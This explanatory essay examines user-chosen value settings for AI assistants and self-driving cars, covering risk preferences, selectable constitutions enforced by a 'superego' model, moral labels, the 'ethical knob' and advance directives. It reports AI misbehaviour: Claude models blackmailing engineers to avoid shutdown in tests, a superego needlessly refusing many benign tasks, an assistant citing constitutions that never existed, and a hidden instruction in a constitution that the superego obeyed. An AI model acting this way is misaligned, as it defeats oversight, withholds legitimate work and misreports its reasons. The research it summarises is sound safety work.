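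If a user leaves the setting blank, the assistant still acts on the model's own risk attitude. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that these attitudes are stable within a model and differ between models. A user who switches assistants without stating a preference may get a different level of caution without noticing.

In the lottery experiment, the main problem was how the risk preference was worded, and better wording largely fixed it. I would not generalize this to all value settings, because the lotteries had explicit odds and payments, and caution was relevant to most of them.

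### When the prompt and the choices disagree

The agent with the prompt and the agent with the choices made different predictions for about a quarter of the questions. When Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both sources, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts and GPT did so in 49%. The researchers attribute the difference to training, since Anthropic trains Claude on written principles while OpenAI relies more on human ratings, but they didn't test that explanation.

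The match rates show which source deserved more trust. Each question had only two options, so exactly one of two conflicting predictions was right. The choices were ahead by 3 points over all questions, and that whole lead must come from the 25% of questions in conflict:

0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12

The user's choices were therefore the correct guide in about 56% of conflicts, and the prompt in about 44%. An agent trying only to predict the user would slightly favour her choices, but Claude favoured the prompt.

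A user who writes "never risk ending up with nothing" may mean it as a command rather than a prediction, even if she broke the rule twice in 13 choices. The experiment scores agents against her later choices, so an agent that held her to her rule would lose points whenever she chose otherwise. OpenAI's current Model Spec doesn't let an inferred preference override an explicit one. Putting the written instruction first makes an assistant more predictable but, judging by these lotteries, slightly less accurate at predicting what the user would choose.

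### How well an agent could have done

The 74% match rate is closer to the best possible result than it looks, because people don't always make the same choice when asked the same question again, so no agent could have reached 100%. Ellis and Huang didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so they couldn't measure the highest achievable rate. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports an older experiment that offers a rough substitute, and four of the hard pairs in the first part of Ellis and Huang's experiment come from it.

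In that experiment, 80 students answered the same questions three times in one session, with other questions in between. On each of the four hard pairs, between 39% and 51% of them gave differing answers, or 45.75% on average. Someone who splits two to one agrees with herself in only one of the three possible comparisons, so the average agreement between two answers is

1 − 0.4575 × 2/3 ≈ 0.695

or about 70%. An agent can beat that figure by always giving the person's usual answer. If everyone wavers equally, each person departs from her usual answer about 19% of the time, and the best possible match rate is 81%. If instead some people never waver and the others might as well toss a coin, the best possible rate is only about 70%.

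Claude's 69% on the hard pairs could therefore be close to the best achievable score or 12 points below it. The estimate is rough because it comes from different people and Ellis and Huang altered the lotteries slightly for the second part. Still, it suggests that much of the agent's apparent error comes from the user.

Some of that wavering is deliberate. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question three times in a row, after telling them they would, 71% still changed their answer at least once. Most of them said they meant to, typically to spread their bets. People who wavered more also showed more Allais-type reversals, which may partly explain why the agents predicted such people badly.

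Other features of the experiment limit how far its result generalizes. Subjects earned $12 on average, including a fixed $5, so little was at stake. The experiment took 27 minutes, so their attitudes had hardly any time to change. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which probably gave past choices an advantage over a general rule. If a strike closes the London airports, a sentence about how much the traveller hates being stranded may help an assistant more than 13 choices between lotteries.

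### Risk attitudes over years and across questionnaires

An assistant might act on a risk setting for years. The best evidence on whether people's attitudes to risk last that long comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. The measures were of three kinds: people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, reports of risky habits such as smoking, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

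The estimated reliability of each kind of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, was 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reported habits and only 0.25 for the tasks. The correlation between people's earlier and later answers fell as the years passed, more clearly for self-ratings and habits than for tasks, where it was lower to begin with. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.8 as a good correlation when people repeat a measure after a week or two, and even the self-ratings fall short of that.

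Agreement between different measures was worse. The average correlation was 0.17, when two measures of the same thing should reach at least 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two such measures put a person in the same half of the population is

1/2 + arcsin(0.17) / π ≈ 0.55

which is barely better than tossing a coin. A user could come out as cautious on one assistant's questionnaire and bold on another's without having changed at all. Self-ratings agreed with each other better, at 0.41, but correlations between the three kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Noise in the individual measures explained very little of this, so they probably capture different things.

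In the lottery experiment, choices were a better guide than words, but Ellis and Huang used those choices to predict more choices of the same kind within half an hour. Bagaïni and colleagues compared people's scores over much longer periods, which may explain why the findings differ. A few recent choices may be the best guide to the next similar one, and a general self-rating may be the better guide to what sort of person the user will be in three years. Neither result supports using a quiz about lotteries to set up a travel assistant.

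It would make more sense for the assistant to start from the user's rough self-rating and then learn from her real bookings, keeping what it learns about flights separate from what it learns about investments. Researchers have tried something similar with permissions, predicting what a user would allow from her past choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that after a bad outcome, the agent could tell the user how likely that outcome had been and ask whether she still wants such decisions. A traveller who has just missed her connection will probably ask for direct flights from now on, but because of projection bias, she has reason to wait a week before changing the setting.

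## Selectable constitutions with adjustable strictness

A risk setting covers a single attitude. A user who wants her assistant to respect a diet, a holy day and her employer's code of conduct would have to write many rules. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets her choose ready-made sets of rules, called constitutions, from a library that includes vegan living, Jewish dietary law and suitability for schoolchildren. She sets the strictness of each one from 1, a "gentle suggestion", to 5, an "absolute mandate".

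A second AI model, the superego, enforces her choices. The software holds back the assistant's plan until the superego has checked it against the rule books and their dial settings. The superego can then allow the plan, block it, suggest a version that complies, or pause and ask the user. A universal floor of hard rules against harmful and illegal actions applies whatever she has selected.

The superego is separate from the assistant, so it can supervise models from different companies without retraining them. Watson and colleagues have built a working prototype and an early version of a marketplace where people can publish rule books and edit copies of each other's.

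### A dinner with kosher at 5 and vegan at 2

Suppose a user asks her assistant to arrange catering for a dinner for 20 people, with a kosher constitution set at 5 and a vegan one at 2. The assistant finds a vegan restaurant that will do it for $900. The superego blocks the plan because vegan food isn't automatically kosher and this restaurant has no certification, and it gives the assistant that reason. The assistant then proposes a $1,000 chicken dinner from a kosher caterer, which satisfies the kosher rules but breaks the vegan ones. Another kosher caterer would serve a vegan menu for $1,400.

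The numbers were enough to rule out the restaurant, but they don't show whether she would pay $400 more to keep the dinner vegan. The assistant should book the chicken if keeping to the vegan rules is worth less than $400 to her, and the vegan menu if it is worth more. One user who picks level 2 may value it at $50 and another at $500. Watson and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as general guidelines or preferences and leave the superego to interpret them, so it could reasonably allow the chicken, suggest the other caterer or ask her. If it asks, her answer may depend on whether it gives the extra price as $400 or as $20 a guest, which sounds like less.

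Level 5 is also incomplete, though it seems clearer. If a rule is truly absolute, breaking it is infinitely bad, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it outweighs any saving. Any caterer might mislabel an ingredient, so a superego that applied level 5 literally would block every dinner. It also needs a threshold for how much certainty is enough. People who keep kosher mostly deal with this by relying on a certifier, and the rule book would have to state which certifiers count.

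Strictness can also mean either how demanding the rules are or how firmly the assistant enforces them. Someone who never eats pork or shellfish might happily order vegetable dishes in an ordinary restaurant, keeping a lenient version of the kosher rules without exceptions. If she sets the standard kosher rule book to 5, the superego blocks restaurants she visits every week, and if she sets it to 2, it may let pork through. She needs an edited copy of the rule book set to 5, which the marketplace allows. Watson and colleagues use a similar contrast between a dislike of eggplant that a person could put up with at a group meal and an absolute refusal of pork. With an edited copy, though, what the assistant blocks depends mostly on the text of the rule book and very little on the dial.

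Rule books set to similar levels raise harder problems. Watson and colleagues describe levels 3 and 4 together as strong recommendations, which leaves the five levels with only three described meanings. It is therefore unclear whether one rule book at 4 outweighs two at 3 that agree with each other. Two rule books at 5 can rule out every plan. Suppose Sabbath rules at 5 forbid the assistant from ordering anything on Saturday, while a nut-allergy rule book at 5 requires it to replace a contaminated lunch that day. Jewish law resolves this conflict, because protecting life overrides the Sabbath, but nobody could infer that from the two settings. The system would ask the user to decide, but she may not look at her phone until the Sabbath ends at nightfall.

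### What the harm tests measured

Watson and colleagues report "up to a 98.3% harm score reduction" in their abstract. That figure comes from AgentHarm, a set of tasks, such as fraud and harassment, that an AI agent ought to refuse. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistant, the superego cut the average harm score from 0.277 to 0.0047. On a separate set of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers, it cut Gemini's rate of such answers from 9.1% to 2.1%.

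These are large improvements in safety, but both tests used the universal floor as the main set of rules. The researchers didn't vary the strictness setting or load a user's own constitution. A superego that refuses every fraudulent request could still fail to enforce a user's vegan diet.

The same tests also show the downside of the extra caution, because AgentHarm includes benign tasks that an agent should carry out. The ranges in the table cover versions of the superego before and after a first round of adjustments.

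| Assistant | Refused harmful tasks | Refused benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 52.6% | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with superego | 99.4% | about 50–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 72.0% | about 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with superego, earlier versions | 100% | about 35–52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with superego, final version | 96.6% | 2.27% |

The superego that scored perfectly on harmful tasks also refused at least a third of the harmless ones. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 of those refusals and judged 11 appropriate, including one of a request that looked like gift-card fraud, and only five clearly wrong. They then fixed most of the problem with a few sentences of plain English, such as one telling the superego to assume that users may use any account they have access to. The fix was easy enough to suggest that ordinary users could adjust a rule book too. But the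 researchers revised the instructions after seeing the superego's mistakes on these same tasks, so it may do less well on new ones.

Needless refusals matter at least as much for a diet as for fraud. Suppose a vegan user would reject 10 of 100 proposed menus, and the superego blocks all 10 but also blocks half of the other 90. It has caught every breach, yet it agrees with her on only 55 menus. The agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.46, so

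kappa = (0.55 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.17

which is about as poor as the relatives' score in the first stroke scenario.

A test of fidelity should start with people who keep the rules themselves. They would choose their rule books and strictness settings, then judge a set of plans without seeing the superego's verdicts. Researchers would count missed breaches and needless blocks separately, and repeat the questions some weeks later to check how consistent each person's judgments are. They would also raise the strictness one step at a time to check that decisions change about where users want them to, since other models told to be more risk-averse by set percentages changed their choices in jumps. Finally, they would compare the whole system with a much simpler one, a single line in the assistant's instructions that reads "I keep kosher". Watson and colleagues outline an experiment that would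 cover part of this, in which a shopping assistant buys groceries for someone with a severe nut allergy.

In their one trial with a large number of constitutions, Watson and colleagues loaded 28 for planning a picnic, and the assistant referred to only a few of them. It also justified its choices by citing a "Rawlsian" and a "Trauma-Aware" constitution, neither of which existed. Watson and colleagues suggest limiting how many constitutions are active at once. The invented ones are the greater worry, because a user who checks her assistant's reasons would think it had followed rules that nobody had given it.

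### Whether a moral label predicts verdicts

A user could also choose a setting much broader than a diet, such as "consequentialist" (judge acts by their results) or "deontological" (follow duties and prohibitions, even when the results are worse). For this to work, the model would have to adopt the outlook the label describes, and applying that outlook to particular cases would have to lead to the decisions the user would make.

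There is fairly good news on the first of these. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on four constitutions of ten articles each. One was consequentialist, one was deontological, and one was a virtue constitution based on Aristotle's ethics. The fourth was a subordinate constitution, under which the model is to take its goals from humans, and it was drawn from Aristotle's notorious account of the natural slave.

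Each model trained on 1,000 examples, half meant to keep it helpful and half concerned with safety. For the safety half, the researchers took harmful requests, such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and had a larger model criticise and rewrite the answers using one constitution. Ruining a co-worker's reputation is wrong under every theory, so the four sets of safety examples probably differed mainly in their reasoning. The team then asked the trained models whether they would endorse 360 general statements, a quarter typical of each outlook.

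Each model's score was the sum of two rankings, each worth 4 points for first place down to 1 for last. The first ranked how strongly the model endorsed its own outlook compared with the other three outlooks, and the second ranked how strongly it endorsed that outlook compared with the other models. The best possible score is 8, and a model that had learned nothing would average 5, or 2.5 from each ranking.

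| Constitution | Trained on many kinds of harmful request | Trained on one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The consequentialist and deontological models clearly moved in opposite directions. The virtue model's perfect score is less informative because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The subordinate models scored no better than chance, though Del Pinal and colleagues attribute this partly to hedging. The version trained on many kinds of request rarely rejected statements about deferring to others, but it also rarely rejected other statements.

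The choice of theory also affected results on a general safety test. The virtue model was the safest of the four when training covered many kinds of harmful request, but the consequentialist model was the safest when training covered only harassment. So somebody who picks a label for its philosophy may also change how the model behaves where the philosophies all agree.

But endorsing general statements doesn't settle what to do in a particular case, such as when the traveller wants to get out of a dinner and is considering an invented excuse. The consequentialist constitution allows judging each act by its own results, which might favour the lie, but also by the rules that would work best if everyone followed them, which probably wouldn't. The deontological constitution lists murder, torture and coercion among its absolute prohibitions but never mentions lying, and it permits exceptions in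 catastrophes for those who want them. Only the virtue constitution, which has an article on truthfulness, gives a reasonably plain answer. Two users could therefore choose the same label in good faith and expect their assistants to write opposite messages.

People's own labels may not predict their verdicts well either. Seakgwa's master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (2024), concerns Genet, a design that lets users choose the moral theory their machine will follow. Most people don't know the philosophical terms, so Seakgwa built three tools to work out a user's theory. One used questionnaires from moral psychology, another asked about values through short scenarios, and the last used thought experiments. Users found all three easy enough, but none sorted people in a way that predicted their moral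 judgements.

The thesis had only 20 participants, too few to rule out a moderate link. Even if all 20 tried every tool, a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Still, the result fits the kidney experiments, in which many people decided by one or two features while reporting that they cared about several. On this evidence, an assistant could reasonably use a broad label to start a conversation about a user's values, but the label alone is a poor basis for action.

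### When trained values carry over

Developers face a related problem, because they can't show a model every situation it will meet. They change the model itself through training, while a user's setting only adds text for a finished model to read. Results from training are still useful for judging how well written values carry over to new situations.

Anthropic found that, in fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. To reduce such behaviour, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the assistant reasoning openly about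 its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

A very different set of examples worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user describes her own ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, but the assistant faces no temptation itself and takes no action. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour stayed at 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it.

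Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped, cutting one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% even though the stories weren't about blackmail. By contrast, training on imitations of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those it was trained on. A user who checks her settings only on the examples she wrote them for could similarly overestimate how well they work in other situations.

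Explanations also affect what a model learns from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues picked out the methods that worked best on a handful of tests, while Lindsey describes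 how such training usually turns out. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other situations might still produce harmful behaviour.

The most promising idea here for users is to give reasons along with rules. An assistant given only the rule "no meat" can't tell whether to buy a leather notebook as a present. If a user avoids meat for the animals' sake, it shouldn't, but if she avoids it for her heart, the notebook is fine and the pasta in cream sauce isn't. We don't yet know whether reasons in a setting help as much as reasons in training, but it would be inexpensive to test.

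### Why dietary and religious rules suit a preset

Rule books are most likely to work where a community already follows the rules. Watson and colleagues give the examples of finding halal food for Muslim users and planning a weekend retreat that respects the Sabbath. Such rules do better than most settings on each of the three questions that decide whether a preset works.

People often keep these rules for decades, so the preference has a good chance of being the same when the assistant acts on it. The studies haven't measured that, but a lifelong vegan asked about milk has long experience of the choice, unlike a patient asked to imagine a ventilator. The rules are also public, so an assistant can look up whether a product is certified, and a friend who keeps the same rules can tell the user when the assistant has made a mistake. Most of the rules are standing limits, so the assistant doesn't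 have to weigh one good thing against another.

The greatest advantage is in cases the user did not foresee. When a new food additive appears, someone in the community works out whether it is acceptable, whereas no comparable body issues rulings for consequentialists. A user who tells her assistant to follow a particular certifier is doing something close to naming a proxy, because people she trusts will apply the rules to new facts.

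This also weakens the case for having the assistant ask. A user who has never eaten pork will soon tire of an assistant that keeps asking whether she wants some, and she might start approving its requests without reading them. Her dietary settings also usually affect only her, unlike moral settings that shift harm onto other people, though a host who sets the menu for 20 guests is deciding for them as well.

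However, members of a community disagree with one another, and "kosher" and "vegan" each cover many practices. Users have to pick the right version, and a stranger may have written the one they find in a marketplace. Watson and colleagues hid an instruction in a constitution that told the superego to ignore requests on a certain topic and have the assistant write a poem about trees. The superego followed the instruction at first. It treated the rule as suspicious and refused only after users had activated it repeatedly, and it followed the rule again once the researchers edited the universal floor to permit the override. A hidden line that favoured one caterer would be less benign than a poem and much harder to notice. For religious and dietary rules, a text that the certifier publishes and signs would be safer than a popular copy.

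## The ethical knob for self-driving cars

The starkest example of a setting that shifts harm onto strangers is a dial for self-driving cars, proposed in *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017). The passenger uses it to decide in advance what the car should do when it can't avoid hurting somebody. At the altruist end, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and at the egoist end it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. At the impartial midpoint, the car counts every life equally and tries to minimise deaths.

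Those three positions are enough only if the car knows who will die. In a real crash it would have to work with probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. Its position, x, is the weight of a passenger's life on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight of anyone else's life is

y = 1 − x

For each possible manoeuvre, the car calculates

weighted harm = weight of a life × probability of death × number of people at risk

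and chooses the manoeuvre with the lower figure.

In one of the paper's examples, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the car's only passenger, while going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The table shows the calculation for three positions of the knob.

| Position of the knob | Weighted harm of swerving | Weighted harm of going straight | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards altruist (x = 0.2) | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Swerves |
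| Impartial (x = 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Swerves |
| Towards egoist (x = 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Goes straight |

The egoist setting raises the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 0.9. The car switches from swerving to hitting the pedestrian at a knob setting of x = 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.64, so it swerves if the passenger chose 0.60 and hits the pedestrian if the passenger chose 0.65.

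The knob also leaves some moral choices to the developer, because a passenger who selects "impartial" hasn't chosen which impartial rule the car follows. Suppose the passenger is safe either way, but going straight has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian and swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight (0.9 expected deaths against 1.8). A car that protects whoever would be worst off, a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, swerves so that nobody faces a risk above 60%. Contissa and colleagues find swerving counterintuitive, because someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a 45% chance of dying if the car swerves and 22.5% if it goes straight.

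### Why let the passenger decide

The main argument for the knob is legal. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save her own life may escape punishment by pleading necessity. The defence generally requires that she faced a present danger she didn't cause and couldn't otherwise avoid, and that her response was proportionate. A programmer who writes the same choice into software is in no danger, so it is doubtful that he could use it. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would accept his decision to save one passenger by killing several pedestrians. The knob would return that decision to a person whose own life is at stake. She might still owe compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge more for an egoist setting.

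The passenger sets the knob before the trip, when nothing threatens her, and this weakens her legal defence. Contissa and colleagues accept that deciding in advance removes one excuse available to drivers. A driver who stays on course and hits several people, when she could have steered into one, can appeal to the difference between killing and letting die. A passenger who sets a rule beforehand can't, because she would have chosen either outcome. Contissa and colleagues still think necessity could excuse her, since she foresaw a danger to her own life. But a court might just as easily conclude that, because she foresaw the danger, she was following a policy and not reacting to an emergency.

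There is also a moral argument for giving users the choice. Jason Millar, who writes on the ethics of robots, bases it on informed consent in medicine. Hot Air's *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014) reprints his suggestion that the law could treat it as a product defect if a manufacturer fails to get the user's consent in situations involving deep moral commitments. *The Ethical Knob* mostly explores the legal consequences of giving users the choice, but an earlier version, *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argued outright that only the user should decide.

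Millar's comparison fits the passenger's own risk quite well. But a patient consents to what a surgeon does to her own body, and a crash can also injure a pedestrian. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates the problem with a pizza delivery. The customer can presume that the delivery driver agrees to be useful to her, but not that he agrees to be run over by her car so that it can avoid hitting a truck.

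### Answering for a decision made in advance

Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, objects that the knob moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer without making it easier to bear. If the customer could foresee an injury when she chose the setting, the injury may even count as premeditated. Still, in a survey Lin cites, 44% of respondents wanted a personal ethics setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide.

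Contissa and colleagues could reply that the knob is meant to make the passenger answerable, as drivers already are. They concede that some settings go too far. If a passenger values her life at 99 times a stranger's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose her to a 2% risk of death, because 99 × 0.02 is more than 1. They leave legislators and courts to decide how much selfishness to allow, and they would hold the manufacturer liable as well if the knob offered an illegal setting.

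As with an assistant's risk setting, that reply is much weaker if the passenger didn't understand what she was choosing.

### Impartial cars for other people

Even a well-informed buyer may want one rule for other people's cars and another for their own. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, run in 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a rule for other people's cars, but 33 for a car they might buy. When people imagined a family member riding with them, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 on a 100-point scale,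 compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers at all costs.

These answers had no consequences for the participants, who were paid 25 cents each to imagine cars that nobody could yet buy. But the pattern has appeared again since. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Joo and Kim in which people trusted passenger-first cars more and were more willing to pay extra for them, even though this didn't match what they thought best for society.

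The passenger's values conflict, which complicates the claim that a knob respects them. As a citizen she favours impartial cars, but as a buyer she favours one that protects her, and she sets the dashboard knob as a buyer.

### One setting for everyone

Gogoll and Müller, whose 2017 argument Bracanović quotes, conclude that the state should impose one setting on all cars. They think choosing a setting is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish but everyone does worse when all are selfish. Suppose a woman is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian in the crash above. If everyone chooses the impartial setting, she has a 50% chance of dying as a passenger and none as a pedestrian, so her overall risk is 25%. The risks for the other combinations of settings are calculated the same way.

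| Her chance of dying in such a crash | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is egoist |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses impartial | 25% | 70% |
| She chooses egoist | 0% | 45% |

She is safer with the egoist setting whatever the others do. But if everybody reasons like this, they all face a 45% risk instead of 25%. Gogoll and Müller expect that even people who begin with a moral setting would switch once they noticed others taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the government to require manufacturers to follow a single maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

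The mandatory setting is not in everyone's interest if people know whether they will usually be inside or outside the car. With these numbers, someone inside the car in more than about 64% of such crashes is safer if all cars are egoist. Gogoll and Müller rely on a thought experiment about which rule people would agree to, which supports their view better than self-interest alone. It also takes account of people who never ride in such cars and would have no knob to turn.

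Bonnefon and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. Their participants mostly opposed laws requiring cars to sacrifice their own passengers to save others, and gave a median likelihood of 21 of buying a car under such a law, against 59 without one. If self-driving cars prevent many accidents, a law that keeps people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents. This is a serious argument against a strict mandate, but it rests on answers about a hypothetical purchase. The researchers themselves warn that these early attitudes may not last.

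Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He compares mandatory settings to a hospital that kills one healthy visitor to give organs to five patients, which would frighten people away from hospitals even if it saved lives at first. His alternative is a car with no rules for choosing one human life over another. But that car would still brake and steer, so its ordinary programming would still affect who gets hurt.

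### What regulators decided

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) came fairly close to Bracanović's position. It concluded that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. It prohibited distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and it did not allow a car to sacrifice one person to save several.

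The Commission did allow general programming to reduce the number of injuries, provided that it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. An egoist setting does not meet that condition, because it lowers the passenger's risk by raising other people's.

The Commission was less clear about self-sacrifice. It held that passengers have no duty to give up their lives for others, but also that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. In its example, a car on a hillside road can either drive over the cliff or hit children playing ahead, and it is hard to see how the car could satisfy both principles. The Commission worried that a programmer's decision, even a correct one, would deprive the driver of a choice about her own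 life. Yet it also expected accountability to shift from motorists to manufacturers and operators, whereas the knob is meant to keep it with motorists. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act followed in 2021, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas.

European Union law is more definite. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, such as those that carry passengers on fixed routes. It forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to put protecting people inside the vehicle ahead of protecting people outside. The second prohibition rules out every knob position above 0.5, but its wording doesn't forbid a car that favours people outside. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing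 Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, adding requirements for automated parking and leaving both prohibitions unchanged.

China issued ethical guidelines for automated driving in July 2025. According to *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025), they prioritise human life inside and outside the vehicle, and developers should minimise harm in unavoidable accidents. Zhang and Woo of Reuters add that, under the guidelines, either the driver or the system is liable, depending on how advanced the system is.

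### The knob that drivers already have

Regulators have had more trouble with an everyday setting, the speed profiles in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The five profiles run from "Sloth" to "Mad Max" and control how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes or changes lanes. If a driver picks Mad Max and the car goes faster as a result, other road users bear part of the added risk, even though the driver isn't choosing a victim.

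The American road safety regulator asked Tesla about Mad Max in October 2025 and stated that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" (Carrier Management, 2025). In Europe, the road safety group ETSC wants regulators to keep such choices from drivers. *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (ETSC, 2026) calls on the EU to reject two speed-related functions, including one for offsetting the car's speed.

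The profiles have another problem that the knob's designers didn't consider. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how software updates change them, sometimes considerably. Some owners complain that "Standard" is too fast, and others find that "Mad Max" drives below the limit. Tesla has removed the older setting, a numerical maximum speed, and doesn't plan to bring it back. The owner still pays any speeding fine. She can at least watch the road and take over, but it is unfair to hold her to a preset whose meaning the manufacturer keeps changing.

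### Which assistant settings resemble the knob

A living will mainly governs its author's own body. The egoist half of the knob is more like a written instruction to give its author the last intensive-care bed ahead of other patients. No hospital would follow that instruction, however firmly the author held the view or however well relatives understood it. Evidence that a preference of this kind is stable and that the machine reads it correctly therefore isn't enough to justify acting on it. The altruist half is closer to a living will because the person who gives up protection chose to, although a passenger with a friend in the back seat is also deciding for the friend.

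Some settings for AI assistants also affect people who never agreed to them. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each user's assistant a personal ethical profile. The assistant might use it to decide whether to offer the user's earlier slot at a public office to a man in a wheelchair, or whether to turn off her ad blocker on an independent newspaper's site. Donati and colleagues would limit the profile to what the law allows, and they accept that it will serve users with opposite values equally well. But the law sets only a minimal standard, and it generally won't stop an assistant from sending the traveller's colleague an invented excuse.

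AI assistants come closest to the prisoner's dilemma when their users compete for shared resources. Suppose 60 people each want a restaurant table in a town with 100 free that night. If every assistant books one, everyone gets a table. If every assistant holds two so that its user can decide later, the first 50 users take all 100 and the last ten get none, although half the tables will sit empty. Each user gains by choosing "keep my options open", so personal settings will probably produce the worse result. A developer could limit every user to one booking at a time, which would be a mandatory setting in Gogoll and Müller's sense.

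Bargaining is different because the other side has agreed to it and can walk away. A seller expects the buyer's assistant to push for a low price, and an impartial assistant would be useless to the buyer. However, the seller hasn't agreed to be lied to about a rival offer, and the colleague who receives the excuse hasn't agreed to bargain at all. A user could therefore reasonably choose how hard her assistant pushes, but her preference is a poor reason to let it deceive people.

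The harm in these cases is also much smaller than in a crash, and the people affected can sometimes protect themselves. A restaurant can charge for late cancellations, and the colleague can ask the traveller what really happened.

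## Living wills in hospital: situations the document did not foresee

Even a preset that affects only its author has to work in situations she never imagined. Living wills have the same problem, and the most thorough study of it in hospitals was SUPPORT, an American research programme of the 1990s. It followed 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses in five teaching hospitals, and 47% of the patients died within six months.

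Connors, Dawson and colleagues, in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995), first observed 4,301 patients. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death. The team then ran a trial with the other 4,804 patients to try to improve care. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's prognosis, and a trained nurse met several times with patients, families and staff to learn what the patient wanted and help plan care.

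The SUPPORT intervention changed almost nothing. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with a doctor, compared with 37% in the control group, and doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no earlier. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists eleven possible explanations, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses and that improving individual decisions was the wrong way to improve care.

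### What the directives contained

The directives may also have given doctors little guidance. Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997) searched the records of the trial's 4,804 patients and found 688 directives, belonging to 569 people (*Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?*).

| | Number | Share of all directives |
|---|---|---|
| Directives in the medical records | 688 | 100% |
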